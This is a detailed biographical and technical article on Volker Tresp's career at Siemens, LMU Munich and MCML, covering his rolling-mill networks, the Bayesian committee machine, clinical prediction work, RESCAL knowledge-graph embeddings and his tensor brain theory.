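# Volker Tresp: career and research at Siemens, LMU Munich and MCML

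## Education, career at Siemens and posts in Munich

Volker Tresp is a German machine learning researcher. He joined the engineering company Siemens at the end of the 1980s and led research teams there for decades. Since 2011 he has also been a professor at LMU Munich (Ludwig Maximilian University), where he leads a research group. He belongs to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which LMU runs jointly with the Technical University of Munich. He first became known for his work on neural networks, models made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training until the output fits the data. Later he turned to knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Munich, located in, Germany".

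### From physics to Siemens

Tresp studied physics at Göttingen and received his Diploma, then the usual first degree in German science, in 1984. He recalls on his LMU Munich homepage that Erwin Neher, who later shared the 1991 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, wrote a letter supporting Tresp's application for a stipend to study in the United States. He went to Yale, where he earned an M.Sc. in 1986, a Ph.D. in 1989 and also an M.Phil. He worked there in the Image Processing and Analysis Group, and his doctoral advisers were Art Gmitro and Gene Gindi. He does not give his department or the title of his thesis.

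A paper with both advisers gives the best clue to what he did at Yale. Gmitro, Tresp and Gindi (1990), in *Videographic tomography. I. Reconstruction with parallel-beam projection data*, described a way to produce tomographic images at video speed. Tomography builds a picture of a slice through an object from measurements taken from many directions. The standard method, filtered backprojection, sharpens each measured profile with a filter, spreads it back across the image plane along the direction it came from, and adds up the results to form the picture. Gmitro and colleagues used an optical system for the spreading step. A sequel by Tresp, Snell and Gmitro (1994), *Videographic tomography. II. Reconstruction with fan-beam projection data*, dealt with rays that fan out from a single point. Their systems took 30 milliseconds per image, which they estimated was about 100 times faster than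 the special hardware in commercial scanners. By then Tresp's address was Siemens in Munich.

Sources differ by a year on when Tresp joined Siemens. Two short CVs, one from the conference series SEMANTiCS and one from the German magazine Digitale Welt, titled *Volker Tresp*, give 1989, the year of his doctorate. His own homepage gives 1990. The sources also differ on the date of his main company award, Siemens Inventor of the Year, which both CVs put in 1996 and the homepage in 1997. The two CVs probably derive from one text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but 1989 and 1996 are the more widely used dates.

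Tresp writes that the award was for his "innovations in neural networks research", without tying it to any one invention. The most likely candidate is his work for the steel industry, but this is an inference. That work began with a neural network for a rolling mill, which *Neural Control for Rolling Mills* (Roscheisen, Hofmann and Tresp) describes.

The CV on the 2018 SEMANTiCS website credits Tresp with more than 70 patent applications. That figure may be older, because SEMANTiCS also published much of the same CV with a talk he gave in 2016. An undated CV in Digitale Welt gives a figure of more than 80, and must be later if both counts are right. Neither CV gives the number of patents granted.

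In 1994 Tresp was a visiting scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the teams of Tomaso Poggio and Michael I. Jordan. At Siemens he was a Principal Research Scientist for a time, and in 2018 he became the company's first Distinguished Research Scientist.

### Panoratio

Panoratio, a company that came directly out of Tresp's team, was founded in Munich in March 2003 and sold software for exploring very large databases. The IT History Society traces the idea to gas turbines in Siemens Westinghouse power plants, where sensors recorded so much complex data that engineers could not analyse it efficiently enough to use the results in running the turbines. Researchers in the Siemens machine learning laboratory therefore developed a program that shrank the data to a manageable size.

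Panoratio's press release, published by Thomasnet as *Software analyzes information from vast data stores*, describes a program that turned a whole database into a single file 30 to 1,000 times smaller. An analyst could load this file into an ordinary laptop's memory and compare any column of the data with any other, without querying a central server each time. Panoratio promised that the compression lost no detail, a strong claim for files that small, but the release contains no test of it. Prices started at $35,000. The company raised €3.2 million in 2004 and had six customers using the software in 2005.

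Panoratio credited the invention to Reimar Hofmann and Michael Haft. Tresp's role was to run the team they came from, and he had published with both of them in 1999 on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probabilities of many variables depend on one another). According to his homepage, the founders have since left the company. He also lists other firms there whose founders once worked with him, including Xplain Data, which Haft started in 2015, and the chip company Horizon Robotics, listed under Kai Yu, a former Siemens colleague.

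### Professor at LMU, principal investigator at MCML

LMU appointed Tresp professor in 2011. He teaches a yearly course on machine learning and built a research team at the university while keeping his teams at Siemens. His exact position at LMU is unclear because the official websites use three different titles.

The contact page *Prof. Dr. Volker Tresp*, from LMU Munich's Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Statistics, lists him as a professor but does not describe the post. In Germany, that title alone does not show whether its holder has a regular chair. LMU's institute page, also titled *Prof. Dr. Volker Tresp*, lists him as "Research Group Leader" in the group for database systems, data mining and AI. MCML's *Research Group Volker Tresp* lists him as "Guest Professor for Machine Learning" in the same group. These descriptions can be reconciled, because "professor" is an academic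 title, "research group leader" describes a job, and "guest professor" suggests a post outside the regular chairs, which would fit his decades at Siemens. He is probably a professor at LMU who leads his own group, the Tresp Lab, but does not hold a regular chair.

It is less certain whether he still works for Siemens. Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *KI-Forschung* introduces him as "langjähriger" (long-standing) Distinguished Research Scientist at Siemens. The interview must date from 2025 or later, since he talks about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. The German word could equally describe someone still in the post or someone who held it for many years and has retired. ELLIS's *Volker Tresp*, an undated profile from a European research network, lists both LMU and Siemens as his affiliations, while the publication database dblp's *Volker Tresp* lists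 only LMU. Neither he nor LMU gives a date for any departure.

Tresp has been a principal investigator (PI) at MCML since the centre began in 2018. MCML is one of six "AI competence centres" in Germany and receives money from the federal research ministry and the state of Bavaria. Albrecht, in *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)*, put its size at around 60 professors and more than 330 junior researchers, and it has grown since. MCML defines PIs, its senior scientists, as professors at one of the two universities who do research on core topics in machine learning and AI. Each leads a group, and the centre connects the groups. MCML's *Volker Tresp Shares Insights on Germany’s AI Future* (2025) called Tresp "Our PI", and its *Research Groups* still listed him as "Core PI" in 2026.

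By July 2026, MCML had listed 160 publications for his group, including some that Tresp did not co-author.

### Doctoral students between company and university

The doctoral students who worked with Tresp at Siemens generally received their degrees from LMU, since a company cannot award doctorates. Before 2011, the professor they worked with at LMU was Hans-Peter Kriegel, who held the professorship for database systems.

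Kai Yu, for example, evidently did his research alongside Tresp at Siemens and took his degree through Kriegel. The title page of Yu's thesis, *Statistical Learning Approaches to Information Filtering* (2004), lists Kriegel, Jiawei Han of the University of Illinois and Bernd Schürmann of Siemens as examiners, but not Tresp. In the same period, Kai Yu, Tresp and Shipeng Yu published a paper on the subject of the thesis. *A Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Information Filtering* gives Siemens addresses for Kai Yu and Tresp and a university address for Shipeng Yu. Tresp presumably guided much of Kai Yu's work, but the thesis does not identify Yu as his student, and formally the two were co-authors and colleagues. Kriegel did more than examine the thesis, as he also co-wrote several papers with Tresp and these younger researchers in 2005 and 2006.

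The professorship let Tresp examine theses himself. He was first examiner of *Tensor Factorization for Relational Learning* (Nickel, 2013), a role that in Germany normally falls to the supervisor, and Gerhard Weikum was second. He was also first examiner of *Exploiting Prior Knowledge and Latent Variable Representations for the Statistical Modeling* (Krompaß, 2015), a thesis on modeling and querying large knowledge graphs, with Steffen Staab as second. Krompaß's own LMU page, *Denis Krompaß*, names Tresp as his supervisor and gives his next job as research scientist at Siemens Corporate Technology, the company's research division. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, lists Tresp in its entry *Yinchong Yang* as the supervisor of Yang, who took his doctorate at LMU in 2018 with a thesis on tensor decompositions for knowledge graphs and sequence data.

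The affiliations listed on papers from these years show how closely Siemens and LMU overlapped. *Tensor Factorization for Multi-relational Learning* (2013), in which Nickel and Tresp summarized their joint work, lists Nickel at LMU and Tresp at Siemens. *Reducing the Rank of Relational Factorization Models by Including Observable Patterns* (2014), by Nickel, Xueyan Jiang and Tresp, lists both Jiang and Tresp at both institutions. Nickel had by then moved to MIT.

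According to his SEMANTiCS CV, Tresp had supervised more than 20 doctoral theses by 2018. His homepage lists more recent students, including Thomas Decker, Aneta Koleva, Shuo Chen and Haokun Chen. Haokun Chen finished in October 2025 with a dissertation on federated learning, in which many devices or sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Rajat Koner submitted a dissertation on image and video understanding the same month. MCML lists it with the group's work, though the listing alone does not establish who supervised it.

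dblp lists many papers that Tresp wrote with Yunpu Ma, Jindong Gu and Zhen Han. Shared papers are weak evidence of supervision, and on many recent ones Ma or Gu is listed last, after Tresp, in the position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Without a thesis or university page to confirm that Tresp supervised them, all three are best described as co-authors.

### Work for the field

Tresp's service to his profession began with Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), one of the most important conferences in machine learning. He co-edited volume 13 of its proceedings, for the 2000 conference. By his own count, he had 16 papers at NIPS between 1990 and 2000, "more than any researcher working in Europe".

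In 2020 he became a fellow of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network that links leading AI researchers across Europe to strengthen European AI. With Kristian Kersting and Paolo Frasconi he directs its programme on "Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning". The programme covers methods that combine learning from data with older forms of AI based on explicit symbols and rules. From 2020 to 2024 he was also a principal investigator in ELISE, a related network funded by the European Union.

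His role at Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") is closer to policy. The organization describes itself as Germany's platform for AI and has had support from the federal research ministry. Tresp has co-led its working group on technological enablers and data science since 2022, and he comments publicly on the state of German AI research mostly in this role. He also took part in two government-funded quantum computing projects, QLindA (2020–2024) and QCHALLenge (2023–2026). Siemens was a partner in both, and QCHALLenge, which is about planning logistics and production lines, also included LMU, SAP, BASF and BMW.

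### The periods of his research

In the 1990s Tresp worked mostly on neural networks for industry, where there were often too few measurements to train a network well. To compensate, he added a prior, which is what a statistical model assumes about a quantity before it sees the data. An engineer's rough formula for a process can serve as one. In the 2000s his interest moved to data about relations between things, and from there to knowledge graphs. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015), a survey he co-wrote, describes the task as predicting missing lines in a network whose points are entities and whose lines are known facts. Many such models use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned from data, that each represent an entity, a relation or a word. To judge whether Munich is located in Germany, the model combines the lists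 for "Munich", "located in" and "Germany" into a score. Since every fact about Munich helps to shape its one list, the model can use what it learned from some facts to judge others it has never seen. From the middle of the 2010s Tresp applied the same idea to human perception and memory, in a theory he calls the tensor brain. In recent years his group has turned to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind today's chatbots.

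## Neural networks and Bayesian methods for industry and medicine

### Rolling steel with too few measurements

A hot rolling mill turns a slab of steel into a plate by running it through successive pairs of rolls. Before the steel arrives, the control system has to set the gap between the rolls of each pair. The right gap depends on the rolling force, which is how hard the steel will push back against the rolls. Under a load of typically several thousand tons, the frame that holds the rolls stretches by several millimetres, yet contracts typically require the plate's thickness to be accurate to within 20 thousandths of a millimetre. A conventional controller corrects the thickness once the plate is moving, but the mill wastes the steel it rolls before the correction takes effect, so a better forecast of the rolling force saves steel.

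Roscheisen and colleagues presented a neural network for this forecast at the NIPS conference in 1991. It used nine inputs, including temperature and rolling speed. Their data came from a new mill and covered about 200 steel qualities, but only a few of these appeared more than 100 times. More data would have been expensive, since a single sheet of metal cost a six-figure sum in dollars and gave three useful data points. The steel industry did have an engineering model, a set of formulas with a huge number of tabulated coefficients that embodied decades of experience. Its forecasts were only approximate, and adapting it to a new mill took several months.

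The network combined the two sources. It had a small number of reference points spread over the possible inputs, each with its own value for the force, and it answered a new input by averaging these values, with most weight on the nearest points. The value c at each reference point followed a simple rule:

c = (sum of measurements + k × model value) / (number of measurements + k)

Here k is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the prior, so it is large when the measurements are noisy and small when the engineering model is unreliable. In effect, the engineering model counts as k extra measurements. If k is 4 and the engineering model gives a force of 100, one measurement of 110 moves the estimate only to 102, because (110 + 400) / 5 = 102. Sixteen measurements averaging 110 move it to 108.

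In practice nobody knows for certain which measurement belongs to which reference point, so Roscheisen and colleagues built the rule into the training. At each step they showed the network either a real measurement or a point calculated from the engineering model, with odds set by k. For this mill, four steps in five used the engineering model. Where there were no measurements, the trained network stayed close to the engineering model, which matters in a plant where wild forecasts are unacceptable.

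On unseen data, the network's mean squared error was 16% lower than the engineering model's. Because this measure squares each error, the typical error fell by only about 8%. When the researchers halved the share of training points from the engineering model, the improvement rose from 18% to 41% on the training data but fell to 14% on unseen data, because the network had started to fit its examples too closely. A standard neural network of the time, also trained partly on points from the engineering model, improved on that model by only 3.1% on unseen data. Without such points, no network outperformed the engineering model. This is good evidence that the prior made the difference, although it comes from a single mill.

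Tresp was the Siemens co-author, but the paper describes the work as a joint university project of Martin Roscheisen, then at the Technical University of Munich, and Reimar Hofmann, then at Edinburgh. Siemens and the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a German scholarship foundation, each paid for part of it.

Siemens later used neural networks in working mills. In *Neural computation in steel industry*, Schlang, Feldkeller and colleagues (1999) listed rolling force and strip temperature among the quantities the company's networks were calculating. Tresp was not an author. The systems they described may not have used the 1991 rule, but they shared its main idea, because each network adjusted a general physical model to a particular mill.

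### The Bayesian committee machine

Tresp's best-known method from the Siemens years deals with the opposite problem, too much data. It is for Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A Gaussian process starts from a prior about the function, usually that similar inputs give similar outputs, and adjusts it to the data. Doing this exactly requires comparing every pair of data points and solving as many equations as there are points. The work grows with the cube of the number of points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, put the practical limit at around 10,000 points, and computers were much slower in 2000, when Tresp published the method in *A Bayesian Committee Machine* in the journal Neural Computation.

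Tresp split the data into groups, trained a separate Gaussian process on each, and combined their predictions. With 10,000 points in ten groups of 1,000, training takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to train a single Gaussian process on all the points.

The difficult part is the combination. Each model in the committee starts from the same prior, so simply multiplying their predictions together would count the prior once for every model. Tresp's formula divides the surplus copies out again. It is easiest to write in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. For M models:

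combined precision = sum of the models' precisions − (M − 1) × prior precision

combined mean = sum of (each model's precision × its mean) / combined precision

If a prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and two models predict 1 and 2 with variances of 0.5 and 0.25, the models' precisions are 2 and 4, and the prior's is 1. The combined precision is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, which gives a variance of 0.2, and the combined mean is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 2.

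The answer equals the higher of the two predictions instead of falling between them because the prior had already pulled both models down towards 0. Without the prior, the first group of data would have given 2 and the second about 2.67. The prior should be counted only once in the combined prediction, so the correction removes the duplicate. Without the correction, the mean would be 1.67, which is too low, and the variance would be 0.17, which is too small.

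The formula is exact only if the groups of data are independent of one another once we know the true values of the function at the points we want to predict. Real data rarely meet this condition fully, but they come closer when each group covers its own region. So Tresp and Anton Schwaighofer, a researcher at Graz University of Technology, later began by sorting the data into clusters, which often reduced the errors drastically.

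Tresp's original experiments used random groups and relied heavily on an artificial problem with five inputs and little noise. Schwaighofer and Tresp ran a tougher test in *Transductive and Inductive Methods for Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, comparing the committee machine with several other shortcuts on four data sets. One task was to predict how far the end of a simulated robot arm was from a target, given the angles of its eight joints. With 40,000 examples and little noise, the committee machine left 0.83% of the variance unexplained, against 2.36% for the best alternative. On Tresp's artificial problem, the figures were 0.20% and 1.12%. In a smaller and noisier version of the robot task, however, the best alternative left 7.84% unexplained and the committee machine 8.31%, probably because the data did not fall into clear clusters. On very noisy data about the age of abalone,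 a kind of shellfish, the methods performed about equally well.

The committee machine took 30 minutes on the large robot task, while the quickest alternative took 3 minutes and the most accurate alternative took 11 hours. But those alternatives produced a compact model that could make new predictions with little computation. The committee machine must be given the points to predict in advance and has to repeat much of its work for each new batch, so it suits a large one-off analysis better than a system that needs instant answers.

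*The Generalized Bayesian Committee Machine* (Tresp, 2000), published in the same year as the original paper, extended the method beyond ordinary numerical prediction to classification, counts and lifetimes. Schwaighofer wrote Matlab code for the original version, and the software archive sods (2005) still hosts that code.

### Weak models and false confidence

Later researchers found two main faults in the committee machine. Deisenroth and Ng showed that its predictions can go wrong where data are sparse, especially if each model has only a few points to learn from. Far from the data, each model's predictive variance is close to the prior's. The formula then adds the models' means instead of averaging them, so errors that would be harmless in one model add up to a large one. If 100 such models each predict 0.05 where the prior mean is 0, the committee predicts about 5.

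Deisenroth and Ng's "robust" version weights each model by how much it has learned, measured by how far its uncertainty has fallen below the prior's. A model that is as uncertain as the prior gets no weight. They trained a model on a million points in less than half an hour on a laptop, and applied the method to data sets of around ten million points.

Reweighting did not fix the other fault, overconfidence. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2018) proved in *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* that as the data and the number of models grow, the variance that either version reports shrinks to zero, even though measurements contain noise that no amount of data removes. With enough data, a user would see predictions with almost no stated uncertainty, whatever their real error. This is a serious weakness because people often choose a Gaussian process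 mainly for its uncertainty estimates.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by drawing one random sample from the whole data set and adding it to each of the other groups. When they combined the models, they corrected for this shared sample instead of the prior alone. They proved that this version's predictions approach the truth as the data grow, though it requires somewhat more computing.

In tests with 450,000 training examples about songs, the original committee machine had a standardized error of 2.69, the robust version 1.34 and the new version 0.73. Always guessing the average would score about 1. On 1.8 million examples of electricity data, where the points were spread more evenly, all three predicted well, with errors of 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.0024. But the two older versions were still badly overconfident, and only the new one gave realistic uncertainties. A rival method that summarizes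 the data with a limited set of points did about as well as the new version on the songs and slightly worse on the electricity data.

Despite these corrections, the original formula is still in use. *Active Learning of Fractional-Order Viscoelastic Model Parameters for Realistic Haptic Rendering* (2025), a study of how realistic simulated touch feels, trained one Gaussian process on each participant's responses and used Tresp's formula to combine them into a model of the whole group. The combined variance depends only on how certain each model is, not on whether the models agree, so the result can look precise even when the participants felt quite different things. *Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration with Bayesian Committee Machine* (2026) also applies the method to calibration, the task of adjusting a model's settings to match observations.

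### Predictions from hospital records

In the 2010s Tresp worked with German hospitals on medical data. Tresp, Zillner and colleagues (2013) named the field they had in mind in *Towards a New Science of a Clinical Data Intelligence*. The Clinical Data Intelligence Project followed, with funding from the federal economics ministry. Its partners included Siemens, the university hospitals in Berlin (the Charité) and Erlangen, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a Fraunhofer institute and the text analysis company Averbis.

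*The Clinical Data Intelligence Project* (Sonntag, Tresp and colleagues, 2016) describes the partners' plan to gather each patient's diagnoses, laboratory values, images, doctors' letters and genetic data in one research database. For legal reasons the system had to run inside the hospitals, with an anonymous copy for outside developers. The partners chose breast cancer and kidney disease as test cases. Kidney transplants suited the project because doctors follow the patients for many years and organs are scarce. In 2013 surgeons in Germany transplanted 2,272 kidneys, while more than 8,000 patients were on the waiting list.

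The project aimed to predict what a doctor would do next, which a model can learn from past records, and, more ambitiously, to work out which treatment would help a patient most. Records alone are a poor guide to the best treatment, because patients who receive different treatments usually differ in other ways too. If women choose a certain drug more often than men and also recover more often, the drug will look effective even if it does nothing. Sonntag and colleagues hoped that complete information about each patient would reduce this problem, but it can do so only for recorded factors.

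In *Predicting Clinical Events by Combining Static and Dynamic Information*, Esteban, Staeck and colleagues (2016) used the records of 2,061 kidney transplant patients at the Charité, who had made 193,111 clinic visits. After each visit, their model predicted whether the patient would reject the kidney, lose it or die within the next six or twelve months.

Their model combined two neural networks to make its prediction. A recurrent network read the visits in order and updated a summary of the patient's history after each one, while a second network handled facts that stay the same, such as blood type. Doctors order only some of the 1,835 possible laboratory tests at any visit, so the researchers recorded each result as high, normal or low, and left all three blank if there had been no test. This worked better than filling the gaps with average values.

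Esteban and colleagues judged the models mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model detects most of the real events with few false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.073 here because the events were rare. The new model scored 0.345, against 0.299 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method that therefore achieved most of the same improvement over chance. The new model did best at predicting deaths within six months (0.467) and worst at predicting kidney losses within six months (0.167), though part of that gap may reflect how often each event happens.

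However, an older model that focused on a patient's last few visits was better than the best recurrent model at predicting the tests, results and prescriptions at the next visit, scoring 0.584 against 0.571. Esteban and colleagues suspected that a patient's distant past matters little for such short-range predictions.

In *Predictive Clinical Decision Support System with RNN Encoding and Tensor Decoding* (2016), Yang, Fasching and colleagues used data on 1,245 patients with metastatic breast cancer to predict the purpose and type of radiotherapy that doctors chose. Since the two choices depend on each other, their model predicted them as a pair. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.874, against 0.842 for a model that predicted them separately. They proposed a system that would alert doctors when they prescribed something outside its top recommendations. An alert would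 mean that a choice was unusual, not necessarily wrong, because the model learned from doctors' decisions and not from patients' outcomes.

Both studies tested their models on stored records, and no doctor used the predictions to treat patients. The 2016 project article likewise describes only plans and early experiments, including one on predicting hospital readmissions. It leaves the final decision with the doctor and warns that people may find it hard to trust software that keeps changing as it learns.

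## Knowledge graphs and the tensor brain

### Learning from connected facts

Most statistical methods treat each example as independent of the rest. This works badly for friends, trading partners or interacting genes, because facts about one are often evidence about another. In *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011) called the use of such evidence "collective learning". They gave the example of guessing a US president's party, for which the vice president's party is an excellent clue because the two have mostly belonged to the same party.

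Tresp already had one answer to this problem, the infinite hidden relational model, which he published in 2006 with Zhao Xu, Kai Yu and Hans-Peter Kriegel. This Bayesian method assigns every entity to a hidden class, and the probability of a relation between two entities depends on the classes of both. "Infinite" means that the number of classes isn't fixed in advance. A person's known relations are evidence about their class, which helps to predict other relations, so evidence spreads through the network. But Bayesian models of this kind usually need slow approximate calculations, which makes them hard to apply to very large databases.

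### RESCAL

RESCAL, which Nickel and colleagues introduced in 2011, replaces the hidden classes with embeddings. It first writes all known facts into a three-dimensional table, with one dimension each for subjects, relations and objects. A cell contains 1 if the database holds the corresponding fact and 0 otherwise.

The method then approximates this huge table with far fewer numbers. Each entity gets a vector **a**, which is a list of r numbers, and each relation gets a matrix **R**, a grid with r rows and r columns. The score for the fact that entity i stands in relation k to entity j is:

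score = **a**ᵢᵀ × **R**ₖ × **a**ⱼ

Suppose r is 2, Anna's vector is (1, 0) and Siemens's is (0, 1). Let the matrix for "works for" have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying Anna's vector by the matrix gives (0, 1), and multiplying that by Siemens's vector gives 1, so the model predicts that Anna works for Siemens. "Siemens works for Anna" scores 0, so the model does not predict it. If Ben has a vector close to Anna's, say (0.9, 0.1), "Ben works for Siemens" scores 0.9 even if the database does not contain that fact.

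The computer finds these numbers by adjusting the vectors while holding the matrices fixed, then the matrices while holding the vectors fixed. It repeats this until the scores match the ones and zeros of the table as closely as possible. A penalty on large numbers keeps the model from fitting the known facts too closely.

RESCAL can learn collectively because each entity has a single vector, whether it is the subject or the object of a fact. Suppose Al was Bill's vice president and Lyndon was John's, and the database lists everyone but Bill as a member of Party X. Al and Lyndon get similar vectors because they belong to the same party. Bill and John then get similar vectors because their vice presidents' vectors are similar, so Bill also scores highly for Party X. An older technique called CP gives an entity different vectors as subject and as object, so Al and Lyndon's shared party would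 not make Bill's and John's vectors similar.

Nickel and colleagues tested the idea on real presidents and vice presidents, hiding the party of a tenth of the people at a time. RESCAL scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gave 0.16. CP scored 0.44. SUNS, another relational method, scored 0.48, rising to 0.74 when the researchers added the running mate's party by hand. RESCAL therefore captured the connection between running mates' parties without this manual step, though the data set had only 93 entities and three relations.

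A larger test used Cora, a collection of citations to research papers in which the same author, paper or venue can appear under several spellings. The task was to identify entries that referred to the same thing. For venues, RESCAL scored 0.911, against 0.807 for the best version of Markov logic networks, which combine weighted logical rules with probabilities. But Markov logic networks did better for authors (0.992 against 0.970) and citations (0.988 against 0.896). They need rules to be supplied or learned first, whereas RESCAL needs only the facts and a choice of r.

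### Scaling up, and what RESCAL cannot do well

Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2012) then applied the method to a whole knowledge base in *Factorizing YAGO*, using the core of YAGO 2, a large public collection of facts. Because nearly all cells of the table are empty, they could rewrite the algorithm so that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of known facts. They trained the model on a single desktop computer with a dual-core processor. It could then score any of the 430 trillion possible facts without further training, for example to rank the people most likely to have been born in Lyon.

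The two papers describe several weaknesses of the method. A 0 in the table can mean that a fact is false or that nobody has recorded it, and RESCAL treats both as probably false. Since nearly all cells are 0, the scores are biased towards 0, which makes it difficult to choose a cut-off between true and false, so ranking candidates is safer. People can rarely interpret the numbers in an entity's vector. Because every relation has its own full matrix, the method does not combine evidence from relations that are noisy versions of one another.

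Another problem is how long the vectors must be, a length called the rank of the model. In a table of who is married to whom among 1,000 couples, each person's row contains a single 1, in a different column from everyone else's, so no row is a combination of the others. To reproduce this table exactly, RESCAL needs vectors with 2,000 numbers, one for each person, which saves no space. Yet half of the facts follow from the other half by the simple rule that if Anna is married to Ben, Ben is married to Anna.

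Nickel, Jiang and Tresp studied this problem in their 2014 paper on reducing the rank. They derived upper and lower limits on the rank a given table requires, and proposed a model that adds two scores, one from embeddings and the other from patterns visible in the graph, such as the marriage rule. The embeddings can then be shorter because they only have to capture what those patterns miss.

The 2015 survey by Nickel and colleagues also discusses this combination, bringing together models based on embeddings and models based on visible patterns. Two of its four authors worked at Google. The survey also covers the automatic construction of knowledge graphs from web pages. Software that extracts facts from text makes many mistakes, and the survey describes how a model of the existing graph can serve as a prior. If the software extracts two different birthplaces for the same person, the graph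 can help decide which is more plausible.

By then embedding models had multiplied, and new papers regularly reported better scores than older ones. A team that included Tresp checked these comparisons by rebuilding 21 models in one software library, PyKEEN, and running thousands of experiments. The team could reproduce some published results only with different settings from those reported, and could not reproduce others at all. Performance depended on the training method as well as the model's design, and several designs could compete with the best when carefully tuned. Some of the field's apparent progress may therefore have come from better tuning.

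### Facts that change with time

An ordinary knowledge graph can't represent a fact that is true only for a while. A temporal knowledge graph gives each fact a time, which adds a fourth dimension to the table. *The Tensor Brain* (Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes single events, such as the signing of a peace treaty, from the lasting states they begin or end, such as war and peace. A model can use dated facts to try to forecast future ones.

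GenTKG, which Ruotong Liao, Tresp and others introduced in 2023, gives this task to a language model. To forecast which country a government will negotiate with next, the system selects relevant past events, using rules about which kinds of event tend to follow one another. It lists these events in chronological order, and the language model fills in the missing name. The researchers adapted the language model with as few as 16 training examples, and GenTKG's forecasts were better than those of conventional methods based on embeddings or rules. However, many events in the standard tests happened years before the language model was trained, so its training text may have contained the answers.

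### The layers of the tensor brain

Tresp's theory of perception and memory grew out of the same mathematics. *How the (Tensor-) Brain uses Embeddings and Embodiment to Encode Senses* (Tresp and Li, 2024) traces it to a 2015 paper, which had no experiments and proposed that facts we know resemble a knowledge graph and events we remember resemble a temporal one. The 2020 version described four layers. *The Tensor Brain* (Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2023) reduced the core to two, with a third for context.

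The representation layer holds the current state of mind as a pattern of activity, spread over 4,096 units in the 2023 experiments. Individual units need not stand for anything in particular. The index layer has one unit for each symbol, including symbols for the dog Sparky, dogs in general, black, "looks at", and each remembered moment. Connections run both ways between these two layers, and the strengths of those from an index unit form its symbol's embedding. The dynamic context layer carries information over when attention moves from one object to the next.

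RESCAL would not have suited this purpose. It multiplies two entities' vectors with a matrix, which Tresp and colleagues consider hard to do in biological tissue. It also needs both vectors at the same time, but the researchers assume that the brain has only one representation layer and must deal with the entities in turn. They call this the "one-brain hypothesis".

### From a scene to symbols

Take a photograph of Sparky on a bench. An image-processing network first converts the whole scene into activity in the representation layer. It then does the same for a box around the dog, and the model chooses a label for what is in the box. The probability of each label depends on how well its embedding fits the current activity:

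probability of label k = exp(b_k + **a**_k · **g**) / (sum of the same expression over all competing labels)

Here **g** is the activity of the representation layer, with each unit between 0 and 1, **a**_k is the label's embedding, and b_k accounts for some labels being more common than others. If the only candidates are "dog", with a score of 2, and "cat", with a score of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%.

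The model now draws one label at random with these odds. Suppose it draws "dog". The index unit for "dog" becomes active, suppresses its competitors and sends its embedding back to the representation layer:

new state = old state + **a**_dog

This feedback is the main difference from an ordinary image classifier, which only outputs the label. Adding the embedding of "dog" to the state makes "mammal" a more likely next label. If the model has identified the dog as Sparky, it may also output that he belongs to Jack, which the photograph doesn't show.

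The context layer then carries a summary to a second box, around the bench, and to a third, which encloses the first two. For the third box, the model draws the relation "sits on". The result is the knowledge-graph statement (Sparky, sits on, bench).

The model can also skip the random draw and add a weighted average of all the candidate embeddings to the state, so that "dog" would count for 73% and "cat" for 27%. Tresp and colleagues call this attention, after the similar operation in language models. It is faster and can run in parallel, but unlike a draw, it never selects a single interpretation, which matters if the black shape ahead might be either Sparky or a puma.

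### Events and facts

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which holds events we experienced, from semantic memory, which holds facts we know without recalling when we learned them. The tensor brain uses the same embeddings and procedure for both.

Each remembered moment has its own index unit. In the simplest case, the unit's embedding starts as a copy of the representation layer's state at that moment, and training then refines it to reproduce the scene's labels. To recall the event, the model activates the index unit, which approximately restores the old state, and then draws labels as it would if the scene were present.

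For semantic memory, the model replaces the embedding of a particular moment with a general one fitted to all past experience. Starting from "Sparky", it might then sample "dog", "black" and "owned by Jack". Facts can also have probabilities, so if Sparky looked happy in 60% of the scenes that showed him, "happy" gets a probability of 0.6. Tresp and colleagues describe semantic memory as what one would expect to remember of a future moment before observing anything about it, which makes it a kind of prior.

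They illustrate the different roles of semantic and episodic memory with an office coffee machine. Semantic memory predicts that the machine works, because it usually does. When Mary finds it broken in the morning, her recent episodic memory keeps her from going back for coffee all day, even though her general expectation has not yet changed.

### What the experiments tested

The 2023 experiments used 4,000 photographs for training and 1,000 for testing, all from a standard collection. Tresp and colleagues added labels for colour, activity and broader classes, and gave each of the 26,430 objects in the training pictures its own index.

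For objects new to the model, the feedback from labels hardly helped. A version without feedback, which also lacked the context layer, got 78.0% of the labels right. A version that always fed back the most probable candidate, instead of drawing one at random, got 77.3%, and the version with attention got 78.1%. The difference was much larger for relations between objects, where the version without feedback and context ranked the right answer first 31.7% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the version with attention. Most of this gain probably comes from the context layer, since a relation is hard to judge without information about both objects.

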